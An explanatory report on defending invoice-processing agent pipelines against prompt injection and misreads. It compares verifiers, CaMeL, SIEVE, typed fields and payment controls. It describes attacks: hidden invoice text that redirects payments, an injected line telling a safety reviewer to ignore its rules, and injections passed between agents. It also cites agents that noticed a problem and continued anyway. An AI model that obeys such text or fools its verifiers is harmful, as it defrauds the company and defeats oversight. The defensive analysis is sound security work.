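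ActGuard's benefit also depends on the agent it protects. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, only 5.36% of attacks succeeded without a defence. ActGuard cut that to zero, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 67.68% to 57.50%. In a separate measurement, ActGuard increased the time per task from 54 to 106 seconds. A company with a resistant model would have to decide whether stopping the remaining attacks was worth completing fewer tasks.

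The manufacturer can split the check into two questions. A verifier has to read the invoice to check whether the extraction agent copied the account number correctly, but the supplier record is enough to check whether the company should pay that account. The verifier that reads the invoice could return only the number it sees, so an injected instruction would have little chance to do harm.

### A faithful copy of a false document

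Checking a result against its source detects mistakes and inventions, but it relies on the source being true. An early version of Text2NGAC's checking program missed every invented permission in two of the four sets of documents. Habib and colleagues then required a source sentence for each permission, and the program caught all of them.

To test the effect of tampering with the document, they next added 24 adversarial sentences to a set of rules for a conference-management system. Some stated a false permission outright, some did so indirectly, and some contained instructions to the model. In 16 cases (66.7%), the pipeline produced the permission the attacker wanted. In 19 cases (79.2%), it produced a well-formed permission, which the checking program accepts by construction. The rule about naming a source gives no protection here because the attacker supplied the source.

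This is a small test in one subject area, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere, but the reason for the failure is more general. The program checks whether the map agrees with the document, and a map that accurately records a false permission does agree. Better extraction wouldn't help when the document states the false permission plainly, and might even make the attack more reliable.

The manufacturer's verifier would fail in the same way. If it checked whether the account number in the record appeared on page 1 of the invoice, the check would pass whether the invoice was genuine or from a fraudster. It would also confirm that the invoice includes a statement that the supplier approved the change. Both the extraction and the verifier's report would be accurate. A provenance record exposes this weakness by showing that the invoice is the only source, but someone still has to decide that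 an invoice isn't enough.

Habib and colleagues suggest controlling who can edit the document, screening it for injections, and having an expert review each permission beside its source sentence. An expert may recognize that a permission makes no sense, but a clerk is unlikely to know a supplier's account number from memory, so showing the clerk the invoice next to the extracted record would only repeat the verifier's check.

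### Attacks aimed at the verifier

An attacker who knows that a second model will read the invoice can include instructions for that model. Wang and colleagues tested this against ActGuard with three verifier models, adding a sentence to the injected text that asked any safety reviewer to ignore its rules and report that the passage was harmless. Attack success didn't rise. They attribute this to ActGuard presenting the passage as material to judge, not as part of the verifier's instructions.

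That is encouraging, but they used one wording and didn't revise it after it failed. An adaptive attack might still succeed, as such attacks did against most of the defences that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested. Gong and Deng did not test an adaptive attack on PlanGuard, but they argue that an attacker would struggle to fit a persuasive message into a structured field such as a date or an amount. This is reasonable for those fields, but their second model also reads the agent's free-text reasoning, which could hold such a message.

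In another attack, Wang and colleagues repeated the same injected text many times, hoping that some copies would escape the search. The attack didn't succeed more often, but when the number of repetitions was high, the agent completed fewer tasks because it used up its attempts. Someone who wanted to delay the manufacturer's payments, perhaps to put pressure on it, could exploit this.

A text can also sway a judge without containing any instructions. Sun and colleagues cite research in which a "null model", which gives the same answer to every question, achieved high win rates on automatic benchmarks. They also cite work by Khalifa and colleagues on how unfaithful written reasoning can undermine the evaluation of agents. A filter that looks for instructions would have nothing to detect in either case. These results are another reason for a verifier to run a check instead of relying on an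 impression of the text.

Impressions can also be too weak to act on. When Sun and colleagues used a model to score 180 recorded attempts from 0 to 1, 139 of the scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55. If the manufacturer released every payment that scored above 0.5, a difference of a few hundredths would often determine whether it released a payment, and a slightly more confident tone in the invoice might change the result.

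### Who has to obey the verdict

A warning is of little use if the next agent can ignore it. In some of the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, an agent mentioned a problem and carried on anyway. Afoud and Wu therefore include authority in their definition of verification, which requires a separate component to produce the verdict and a controlling program to enforce it, so the agent can't treat it as advice. After a fixed number of rejections, the system must stop and name the check that failed.

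One test of part of this design used an 8-billion-parameter model on ten questions that required several searches. Two versions without verifiers answered none of the questions and ran until they hit a limit. A version with verifiers and no planning stage answered eight and declined the other two. Simple programs made eight of the nine corrections, for instance by checking whether an answer appeared in the search results. The model judges contributed little, though they ran on the same small model as the working agent.

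The pilot had only 47 runs on five distinct questions. The verified versions also had other controls on the agent's loop, and Afoud and Wu say they couldn't separate the effects of those controls from the effect of the checks. They didn't compare binding verdicts with advisory ones either, so the case for enforcement rests mainly on reasoning.

*Team of Rivals* lets any of several reviewing agents reject a result, even if the others approve it. The system sets the acceptance criteria before work begins. Rejected work is retried, and a person steps in after repeated failures. The developers report that the system stopped over 90% of errors before a user saw them, and that the checks added 38.6% overhead. In the test with nine supplier invoices, extraction took four attempts for one supplier and two for each of the others.

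Every retry gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. Suppose a verifier misses 5% of wrong values and the extraction agent produces a wrong value every time. If the verifier's misses are independent, the chance that a wrong value passes within four attempts is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%. The risk grows if the verifier explains each rejection, because the agent can then learn to produce values that pass without reading the invoice any better. For a bank account number, the manufacturer could allow one retry and then send the invoice to a person.

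Permission to stop a payment should also be treated differently from permission to release one. If an attacker deceives a verifier that can only stop payments, the worst result is a missed warning or a delay, like the wrongful rejections in the test by Safin and colleagues. If the verifier's approval is enough to release money, deceiving it can lead directly to a loss. The manufacturer could let every verifier stop a payment, but not let any verifier that reads invoices release one on its own.

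### Four verifiers and four failures

The table compares four ways to check the manufacturer's invoice. "E" marks cells based on an experiment with a similar check and a similar failure, and "R" marks cells based on reasoning. None of the experiments measured actual payments to suppliers.

In Kulkarni and Kulkarni's experiments on misread values, the system made fewer errors when a verifier compared its answers with the document. ActGuard tested verifiers against hidden instructions. When GPT-4o mini was both agent and verifier, 1.60% of attacks succeeded, compared with 2.14% to 2.50% when the verifier ran on one of three other models. The other models mainly helped by raising fewer false alarms. The agent completed 39% to 48% of its tasks under attack with those verifiers, compared with 24% when GPT-4o mini was the verifier.

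In tests of false approval claims, Hu's monitors often accepted an unsupported claim, while the validator tested by Safin and colleagues approved no unsafe task. Those tests didn't compare verifiers that used the same model as the first agent with verifiers that used a different one. The entries for the program assume that the supplier record is correct and that no agent reading incoming mail can change it. Two of those entries draw on tests by Safin and colleagues and by Tran-Truong and colleagues, in which a program checked each action against fixed rules.

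| Verifier | Misread digit in the account number | Hidden instruction to change the account | False bank account in plain view | False claim that someone approved the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same model in the same conversation | Probably misses it (R) | Probably misses it if the agent has already obeyed (R) | Misses it (R) | Probably misses it (R) |
| Same model in a fresh conversation, with the invoice | Catches some (E) | Catches most fixed attacks (E) | Misses it (R) | Unreliable (E) |
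| Different model, with the invoice | Catches more if its errors differ (R) | Catches most fixed attacks (E) | Misses it (R) | Unreliable (E) |
| Program using company records | Catches it (R) | Doesn't detect the instruction, but blocks the changed account (E) | Catches it (R) | Ignores the claim and applies the company's own rule (E) |

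## Can a pipeline be built so that document text cannot choose its actions?

Yes, a pipeline can be built this way if the company decides which actions to allow before any model reads the document, and ordinary software enforces that decision. Hidden text in an invoice then can't add a second payment or forward an email. But the invoice can still supply a false amount or account number for a payment the company did plan. Preventing that requires rules about where each value may come from, and in tests the strictest rules also stopped many legitimate tasks.

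### Deciding before reading

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted content, it must be impossible for that content to trigger a harmful action. The patterns limit what a misled model can do, on the assumption that attackers will sometimes mislead it. Of the six, the ones below suit documents best.

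In plan-then-execute, the agent lists its tool calls using only the user's request, then makes those calls. For example, if a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and email the boss. Text hidden in a calendar entry can't add another step, though it can change what the email says. PlanGuard checks an agent's actions against a list made in much the same way.

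The manufacturer's pipeline fixes the order in which its five agents run, but each agent still chooses its own tool calls. The intake agent has access to the mailbox, so an instruction like the one in the October 2026 campaign could make it forward an email. To prevent this, a program could fetch each email and give the text to the model, which would then need no tools.

The plan also has to come from the manufacturer. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the initial prompt as a gap in designs of this kind. If the manufacturer's orchestrator based its plan on the supplier's email, an attacker who wrote that email could control the plan.

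The map-reduce pattern uses a separate, isolated model to read each file. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that has to find this month's invoices in a set of files and email them to the accounting department. If one model reads everything, a malicious file can make it collect other files and send them to the attacker. Under map-reduce, each file's model answers only yes or no to whether the file contains an invoice. A program collects the files marked "yes", and another model writes and sends the email. A malicious file can then at most get itself marked as an invoice, which the attacker could also achieve by sending a real invoice. The last model has to attach the files without reading them, because hidden text in a file could otherwise change what it does.

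In the two-model pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted content, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. When the quarantined model finds an email address, for example, ordinary software stores it under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model can then request a message to VAR1, and the software inserts the address when it makes the call. The privileged model never reads the address, so text hidden in it can't influence the plan.

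### A reader that can only fill in fields

Hiding every value is too strict when the next agent has to base a decision on one. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets the quarantined model pass on only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false answers and choices from a fixed list, none of which has room for a sentence. It also limits the length of lists, since a long series of numbers could encode a message. Anything else stays in a hidden variable.

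They built a shopping agent, a calendar agent and a bug-fixing agent this way. The shopping agent never reads customer reviews. Instead, a quarantined model turns each review into two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The attack success rate fell to zero for all three agents.

The manufacturer could rebuild its extraction agent on the same lines:

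| Field | What the extraction agent can return |
| --- | --- |
| Document type | Invoice, credit note, reminder or other |
| Supplier | An entry in the company's supplier list, or "unknown" |
| Purchase order | The number of an open order, or "none" |
| Goods | For each item, a line number on the purchase order and a quantity |
| Amount | A number with two decimal places |
| Due date | Three whole numbers |
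| Bank account | A string in account-number format, which no later model reads |
| Problems | Choices from a list, such as "illegible amount" or "two account numbers" |

The hidden passage may still mislead the extraction agent's model, but the claim that the supplier has confirmed a new account never reaches the approval agent because there is no field for it. The intake agent needs the same limits because it reads the email. Even the field for reporting problems has to be a list of choices, since a free-text warning could carry an injection to the next agent.

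A correctly formatted value can still be false, and Jacob and colleagues state explicitly that their method is not meant to prevent attacks that use false information.

### CaMeL: following each value to its source

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, adds a record of where every value came from. It uses the two-model pattern, but the privileged model writes its plan as a short Python program. For the manufacturer's invoice, a simplified version might look like this:

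```
invoice = read_file("invoice.pdf")
fields = reader("Find the order number, amount and account", invoice)
order = get_order(fields.order_number)
if fields.amount == order.amount:
    pay(account=fields.account, amount=fields.amount)
else:
    hold(invoice)
```

The privileged model writes this program before the invoice is opened, and "reader" stands for the quarantined model. A special interpreter runs the program, labels each value, and carries the labels along as it computes new values from old ones. This technique is called information-flow control. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual labels, which mark data as trusted or untrusted and as public or secret. The account number here is untrusted because it came from the invoice.

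Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as a small function that takes the call and its arguments, then allows or denies the call and gives a reason. The manufacturer could use a policy that denies any payment to an account number that came from an invoice. Each policy checks one call at a time, so policies alone cannot enforce a rule that depends on earlier calls, such as never paying the same invoice twice.

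When it first appeared, CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request after it. The reduction in completed tasks was comparatively modest, according to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026). *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two injections got through in the original evaluation. One involved a payment specified in a document, which CaMeL's designers had excluded from the attacks they meant to stop. The other was a quirk of the scoring, which counted an accurate quotation from a hotel review as a successful attack.

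Later tests confirm CaMeL's security but show a larger drop in completed tasks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with a program that rewrote its attacks after seeing which ones worked. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it reduced task completion more than any other. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports an adapted run of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo in which none of 629 attacks succeeded. The agent completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own system.

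Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with and without its policies. With GPT-5.2, it completed 66.7% of the runs without policies and 37.5% with them. Across two models, attacks succeeded in five of the 622 completed attack runs without policies and in none with them. On this benchmark, then, planning before reading stopped nearly all the attacks, and the policies stopped the rest but left many more tasks unfinished. Planning worked this well partly because, in about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that the user's task would never include, and a fixed plan blocks such actions even without policies.

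Two of the five successful attacks worked because the plan fixed almost nothing in advance. In one, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's text determined which branches ran. A plan protects a company only if it rules out actions an attacker might want.

Garby and colleagues also found mistakes in how the interpreter tracks labels. For example, inserting an untrusted value into longer text makes the program treat the value as trusted. At the manufacturer, an invoice number could lose its label when it became part of a payment reference. Their own system, Randori, runs on an interpreter with machine-checked security proofs. It completed 75% of the banking runs with GPT-5.2. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

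### Data that turns into instructions at a handoff

CaMeL protects a single agent, but a chain of protected agents can still fail. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked an orchestrator to send a coworker a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent fetched the applicants from a database in which the researchers had planted an instruction, and another could send Slack messages and emails. All three agents used CaMeL. The database agent and the orchestrator kept to their plans because they treated the planted text only as data. But the orchestrator included the summary, with the planted instruction, in its request to the messaging agent. That agent's privileged model treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it followed the instruction and added an email to the attacker.

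Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each handoff into a message and a set of variables. The receiving agent's privileged model receives the message but not the contents of the variables. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on tool output. The manufacturer's orchestrator could then write "Pay this invoice" and pass the amount and account as variables, but it couldn't quote a remark from the invoice in the message.

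They tested this on a version of AgentDojo that splits the work among several agents, with 949 attack cases for each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. Without protection, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5, so CaMeL could not have improved GPT-5.5's score. But these were fixed attacks, and the researchers warn against taking GPT-5.5's score as immunity to adaptive ones.

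### SIEVE: asking a model only when the rules don't settle it

CaMeL can't take a step its program didn't foresee. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SIEVE*, try to keep some of that flexibility. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a model converts the user's request into an intent graph. Each node is an expected tool call, and each connection shows which call may follow which. The graph also binds every parameter of a call to a permitted source, in one of three ways:

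- A literal binding fixes the value in advance, such as a transfer of exactly $50 that the user requested.
- A field binding names one field in the result of an earlier call, such as the amount in the extracted record.
- An output binding names only the earlier call, because the value is somewhere in free text.

When the agent proposes an action, a program looks for a node that is due and uses the same tool. If exactly one node fits and every parameter matches its bound value, the action goes ahead with no further check. If the tool or a value doesn't match, the action is a deviation. If several nodes fit, or a value comes from free text, the action is unresolved. SIEVE consults a language model about both deviations and unresolved actions.

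That model judges whether the action is necessary for the user's task, and its judgement makes up 70% of a score between 0 and 1. The similarity between the request and the agent's stated reason, the reliability of the source, and the safety of the tool make up 10% each. SIEVE blocks actions that score 0.5 or less, approves those that score at least 0.8, and refers the rest to the user. Sending money gets the worst possible safety rating, which adds nothing to the score. A payment rated 0.9 for necessity, 0.8 for similarity and 0.5 for reliability would score 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.76, so SIEVE would refer it to the user.

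With SIEVE, the average attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 11.99% to 0.34%, and the agent completed 87.6% of ordinary tasks, compared with 89.7% without a defence. On AgentLure, which is harder because its attacks resemble legitimate task content, the rate fell from 33.1% to 5.94%, and the agent completed 97.5% of ordinary tasks. With IPIGuard, which holds the agent to a fixed graph of tool calls, 2.81% of the attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 42.5% of the tasks. SIEVE called its judging model about twice per task, compared with 3.6 times when the model reviewed every monitored action.

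In the adaptive test, another model was given SIEVE's scoring rules and rewrote each attack once, which raised the success rate to 7.5%. This was a mild test, and an attacker with many attempts would probably do better, because the unresolved cases still depend on a language model's assessment. In a separate test on AgentDojo, removing the necessity judgement from the score raised attack success from 0.53% to 4.95%.

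### The planned payment with a false account

Liang and colleagues introduce SIEVE with a case much like the manufacturer's. A user asks an agent to pay a bill. The bill contains the real payee's account and an instruction to pay an additional "service fee" to another account. Both payments use the same tool, follow the reading of the bill, and take their details from it. Neither a permission to make payments nor a label that only marks data as "from the bill" can therefore distinguish them.

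SIEVE's rules can sometimes distinguish the task's payment from the fee. If the graph contains one payment and the agent has already made it, the fee is a deviation. If the agent tries to pay the fee first, the program compares the account with the field specified in the graph and finds a mismatch. But if the bill is plain text with no separate fields, the program can't tell the payments apart, and the judging model has to decide which one belongs to the task.

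If the attacker adds no fee but replaces the account number on the €12,480 invoice, the extraction agent puts the false number in the account field. The graph specifies that field as the source of the account, so the values match, and SIEVE would release the payment without calling a model.

Every attack that beat SIEVE replaced all of the instructions that the user had asked the agent to follow. In the 19 successful attacks on AgentLure, the instructions were a task description in an outside source, such as a calendar event or an email. Nothing in the run showed what the original description had been, and Liang and colleagues conclude that such cases need a trusted reference from outside the run. In the two successful attacks on Randori, the attacker had replaced a file of payment instructions.

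Filters do no better with such a document. In one of Ma and colleagues' tests, the attacker's text looked like payment details on an ordinary bill, and no sentence in it read as a command. A classifier that had stopped every fixed attack passed the bill unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker.

What these designs guarantee is therefore fairly narrow. If the plan comes from trusted sources and the software enforces it correctly, a document can't add an action that the plan doesn't contain. It can still select among the branches in the plan, and it can fill in any value that the plan takes from it. For the manufacturer's invoice, each added restriction closes a different route:

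| What the attacker wants | Fixed plan | Fixed plan and typed fields | Both, and the account may not come from the invoice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add a second payment or forward an email | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Tell the approval agent that the supplier confirmed the account | Possible | Stopped | Stopped |
| Have the invoice held instead of paid | Possible | Possible | Possible |
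| Raise the amount | Possible within the tolerance of the three-way match | Possible within the tolerance | Possible within the tolerance |
| Replace the supplier's account | Possible | Possible | Stopped |

With a 2% tolerance, for example, the invoice could be €249.60 too high. The rule in the last column works only if the company has another source for the account, such as its supplier record. Even then, the invoice determines which supplier the program looks up.

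### What the restrictions cost

Planning before reading and restricting the use of values have separate drawbacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the effect of planning first by running CaMeL without policies on a set of industrial maintenance tasks. The share of completed tasks fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Dividing each handoff into a message and variables lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures happened because the agent discovered only partway through that it needed a step its program didn't include. In others, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program continued with that data. Better models write better plans, so the loss from planning first will probably keep shrinking.

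A more capable model may not reduce the number of tasks that the policies block. In tests by Garby and colleagues, both models completed exactly 37.5% of the banking runs once the policies were on. No model can complete a task that requires a forbidden use of data, and such tasks are common. Ma and colleagues found that in 11 of the 16 banking tasks, the user names the action but leaves details such as the amount or the recipient to a document or another outside source. An agent can't pay bills unless the policy lets a bill determine the payee, and a policy that allows this also allows payment of a false bill.

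Some designs loosen the rules in specific places. Randori lets a plan mark a particular value from an untrusted source as trusted in advance. With Qwen3.7-plus, these exceptions raised completed runs from 62.5% to 75%, but they also made the two successful attacks possible, which the system blocks when exceptions aren't allowed. FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), hides a tool's result from the planning model only when the result would make the conversation less trusted or more confidential. The planner can also inspect a hidden value if the answer has a restricted form.

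CaMeL also takes engineering work. Its privileged model needs the exact format of every tool's output in advance, so someone has to document all the tools, and someone has to write policies for each kind of work. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests on AgentDyn because it would have needed so many policies. They cite an earlier evaluation of CaMeL on AgentDyn in which no attack succeeded, but the agent completed no tasks.

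The drawbacks would probably be much smaller for the manufacturer than these figures suggest. The benchmarks give an agent a new request each time, so a model has to invent a plan on the spot. The manufacturer repeats one task thousands of times, so its staff can write the plan once, review it and improve it when an invoice doesn't fit. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make a similar case for agents built for one application. They consider it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models, and recommend combining several patterns.

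The main loss would be flexibility. A supplier might combine two orders in one invoice, or add a note that a credit from last month covers part of the amount. An unrestricted agent could read the note and adjust the payment. The restricted chain has no field for the note and would have to send the invoice to a person. If this happened with 5% of 1,000 invoices a month, staff would handle 50. The company can test the new fields on old invoices to find its own percentage before it changes anything.

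## Which controls limit the loss when agents and verifiers fail?

The most useful control is to compare the bank account on an invoice with the one in the supplier record, which catches both a misread digit and an attacker's account. It works only if no agent that reads incoming documents can change the record. If the comparison misses a bad payment, payment limits and delays can keep the loss small. People correct many misread fields, but there is little evidence on how often they notice a fraud that an agent has presented as routine. Restoring the agents to an earlier state after a bad payment doesn't bring the money back, and in one experiment it caused a second payment every time.

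### Checks on the amount

Suppose the €12,480 invoice is for 200 parts at €52 each, which comes to €10,400, plus 20% tax of €2,080. A program can redo this arithmetic instantly. If the extraction agent reads the total as €12,430, the amounts no longer add up and the program stops the invoice. Gosmar and Zenezini describe a system that runs checks like this and also tests whether the invoice date comes before the due date and whether the tax rate is legal.

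When the arithmetic checks pass, the system raises its confidence in the tested fields to near certainty, so it sends fewer documents to human reviewers. This is reasonable for misreadings, because a random error rarely leaves every sum intact. But a competent forger would make the amounts add up, so the forged amounts would receive the same confidence.

Duplicate detection compares each invoice's supplier, number and amount with those of earlier invoices. It catches the copy that a supplier sends with a reminder, unless the extraction agent reads the invoice number differently the second time. A looser rule, such as the same supplier and amount within 60 days, would still catch that copy but would also flag the monthly rent. For goods, checking against the purchase order is a better test, because a program can block any invoice that would take total payments above the order's value.

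The program then does the three-way match. If only 180 of the 200 parts had arrived, it would approve €11,232 and hold the rest. A model may be needed to recognize that two differently worded descriptions refer to the same part, but ordinary software should compare the quantities and prices.

An invented invoice has no purchase order, so it fails the match. It can still get through if it is for a type of purchase that companies exempt from the match, such as legal fees or software subscriptions, which leave no record of goods received. The false invoices in the October 2026 campaign were in the name of a cybersecurity company, so they could have been exempt. For exempt purchases, the manufacturer can require approval from the employee who ordered the service.

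### Checks on the bank account

None of these checks covers the bank account, but a program can test the IBAN's two check digits, which follow the country code. It moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number (from A = 10 to Z = 35), and checks that dividing the result by 97 leaves a remainder of 1.

For example, the Austrian specimen IBAN AT61 1904 3002 3457 3201 becomes 1904300234573201102961, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. If the extraction agent reads the last 3 as an 8, the remainder is 74, so the check fails. Misreading one digit raises or lowers the number by d × 10^k, where d is between 1 and 9. Because 97 is prime and divides neither d nor 10^k, the remainder always changes. If several characters are wrong at random, about one number in 97 still passes.

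An attacker's real account still passes. Comparing the number with the supplier record exposes both the attacker's account and the misread digit.

Banks provide a partial backup. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the name on the account and warn the payer if they differ. The payer can still go ahead, and a business can opt out of the check when it submits payments in batches. The manufacturer's software should therefore hold a payment after such a warning instead of letting the payment agent decide.

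The table assumes that the supplier record is correct and that the company requires an order for the purchase.

| Control | Misread amount | Misread digit in the account | Same invoice sent twice | Invoice for goods never ordered | Attacker's account on a real invoice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic on totals | Usually catches | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Duplicate detection | Misses | Misses | Usually catches | Misses | Misses |
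| Three-way match | Catches above the tolerance | Misses | Catches if it counts earlier invoices | Catches | Misses |
| IBAN check digits | Misses | Catches | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Supplier record | Misses | Catches | Misses | Catches if the supplier or account is unknown | Catches |

### Who can change the supplier record

Suppliers sometimes change banks, and a company might have an agent update their records. Suppose the hidden passage in the invoice leads the orchestrator to request an update, and the agent writes the attacker's account number into the supplier's record. When the program later compares the account number on the invoice with the one in the record, they match because both came from the same invoice. A more patient attacker could change the supplier's phone number first and the account a few weeks later, so that a call to check the account would reach an accomplice.

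An agent that can create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments has powers that finance departments normally divide among several people. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) identifies this concentration of authority as a bigger risk than invented figures. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". On that view, if the agent that reads invoices can also edit the supplier record, anyone who sends the company an invoice can in effect edit it too.

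The manufacturer can let its agents propose a change but not make one. The employee responsible for supplier records then calls the supplier, using a phone number that was in the record before the request arrived, and asks for the new account number. Reading the number out and asking the supplier to confirm it would be a weaker check. If the supplier's phone number changes, the employee must confirm the new one by calling the old one. For a new supplier, the employee has to find a phone number independently, for instance in a signed contract.

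That employee should not be able to release payments, and the payment agent should be able to read the record but not write to it. This separation has to exist in the login credentials, because five agents that share one login all have the same rights, whatever their instructions say. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity, defining separate roles for reading and acting, and preventing agents from changing their own privileges. They also warn against checking permissions only when the system starts, because an attacker can exploit an outdated approval.

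### Limits and delays

Suppose the bank lets the payment agent send at most €15,000 per payment and €60,000 a day. Neither limit would stop the €12,480 payment, but together they restrict the loss if the failure repeats. If an employee reviews the previous day's payments every morning, a misled agent can lose roughly €60,000 before someone notices. If nobody checks for ten working days, it can lose €600,000. A per-payment limit alone is not enough, because an attacker can split a large sum into smaller payments.

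A lower limit for recently changed accounts would stop this invoice. The manufacturer could, for example, require a person to release any payment above €1,000 to an account that has changed in the past 30 days. The bank or a separate payment program should enforce the limits, because the model may not follow a limit that is only written in the agent's instructions.

Delaying payments helps because a euro instant transfer normally arrives within ten seconds, leaving almost no time to cancel it. The manufacturer can hold a payment to a changed account for two working days and notify the supplier through its old contact details. The delay is useful because of this notice, since only the supplier is certain to know whether the account is wrong. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an earlier finding that holding agents' external actions in a buffer for validation reduced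 irreversible mistakes.

The drawback is an occasional late payment or lost discount. Fraudsters exploit worry about these outcomes, as they did in the October 2026 emails with a discount that was about to expire.

### What human reviewers add

Gosmar and Zenezini's system sends a document to a person when it fails a check or when its confidence score falls below a threshold, usually set between 80% and 90%. The system can also run several models on the same document and flag the fields where they disagree. The reviewer sees the document next to the extracted fields, with the doubtful ones highlighted. A review takes about 45 seconds, compared with 120 seconds to process an invoice by hand. In the 100-document test, human corrections removed about four fifths of the errors that remained after the automatic checks.

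The system's 97% automation rate is the share of documents (926 of 955) that stayed in the pipeline and didn't need an older system or a manual web form, whether or not they were correct.

The staffing estimate also calls for caution. Gosmar and Zenezini assume that people review 15% of a hypothetical 100,000 invoices a year. At 45 seconds each, that takes just under 190 hours, yet they assign five full-time employees to it, who would work about 8,800 hours if each worked 220 eight-hour days. They say the staffing covers overhead beyond handling documents, but they don't break it down. The manufacturer would learn more by timing its own staff for a month.

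They also didn't measure whether reviewers became less careful over time, and I know of no direct measurement for invoice work.

People who search for rare targets, as airport baggage screeners do, tend to miss a larger share of them than people who search for common ones. The same may be true of a clerk who corrects smudged digits every day but sees a fraudulent account number perhaps once a year. The manufacturer can measure the problem by adding test invoices with false account numbers to the queue and counting how many the clerk stops.

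Reviewers who see only an agent's summary are worse off, because the invoice may have influenced the summary. OWASP lists this among the risks for agent systems and reports that confident, polished explanations have misled people into approving harmful actions, but its announcement gives no figures for how often this happens. Reviewers may also fail to use evidence that is on screen, as the agents usually failed to do in the Villanova University study of failed runs.

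For a bank account, the most useful screen would show the account number on the invoice, the account number in the supplier record, the date of the last change and the accounts used for earlier payments. A program can fill in all of this from company records, without an agent's recommendation.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide when a person must approve an action. Otherwise, an injected instruction could cause the agent to skip approval. They also suggest requiring several agents to approve moderate-stakes actions, and a person as well for high-stakes ones. The manufacturer should treat every change of account as high-stakes.

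### Finding everything the invoice affected

Suppose the payment goes to the attacker on Monday, and on Thursday the supplier calls to ask where its money is. The manufacturer's staff should ask the bank to recall the transfer, though this may fail if the attacker has already moved the money. They should also suspend the payment agent's access to the bank and quarantine the affected batch by holding every invoice that might have the same problem.

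The batch of documents and outputs that may be affected depends on the cause of the failure. If the system misread a document, the batch includes others that went through the same scanner, parser and model version. An attack may also have affected other messages from the same sender or with the same hidden text, so the batch includes those instead. It also includes anything the misled agent wrote later in the same conversation, even about other suppliers, because the hidden text was still part of its input. Starting a new conversation for each invoice keeps the batch small.

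The next step is to trace what came from the bad invoice. If every stored value includes the invoice's ID, a program can find the affected extracted fields, match result, approval, supplier record changes and payment. It should also search the agents' saved notes and memories. Without these IDs, staff would have to recheck everything since Monday, or about 200 invoices at 1,000 a month.

Human corrections need tracing too. Gosmar and Zenezini's system uses each correction to revise its extraction and parsing instructions, then applies the revision to similar documents in the queue. A reviewer's mistake could therefore affect invoices that the reviewer never opened. The system numbers the versions of its instructions, which would help staff find the documents that each version affected.

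Deleting the bad text from a conversation may not remove its influence either, because model servers often keep the results of earlier computation to avoid processing the same text again. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that this leftover state changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, although the deleted text was no longer in the request. This happens only when a server session keeps the state after the operator abandons part of a conversation, so the manufacturer should start a new session after an incident.

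### How restoring an agent can repeat a payment

Many agent systems save checkpoints, which are copies of their state that they can return to after a crash. Restoring a checkpoint changes the agents' records but not the bank's:

| Time | Agents' record | Total sent by the bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:00 | Approved, not paid; checkpoint saved | €0 |
| 10:01 | Paid | €12,480 |
| 10:02 | The software crashes | €12,480 |
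| 10:03 | Checkpoint restored: approved, not paid | €12,480 |
| 10:04 | Paid | €24,960 |

Payment services usually prevent duplicate payments by asking for a unique reference with each request. If a program crashes and sends the same request again, the service recognises the reference and doesn't pay twice. But a language model may write a new reference when it repeats the step, and the service would then treat the request as a new payment.

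Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested checkpoint restoration with a coding agent and a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all ten trials where they restored a checkpoint, and in none of the ten trials without a restore. The test used one model, and they deliberately placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so it doesn't show how often duplicate payments happen in practice. They also collected reports of repeated or stale actions from users and developers of 12 agent frameworks, including emails that were sent again and customers who were charged more than once.

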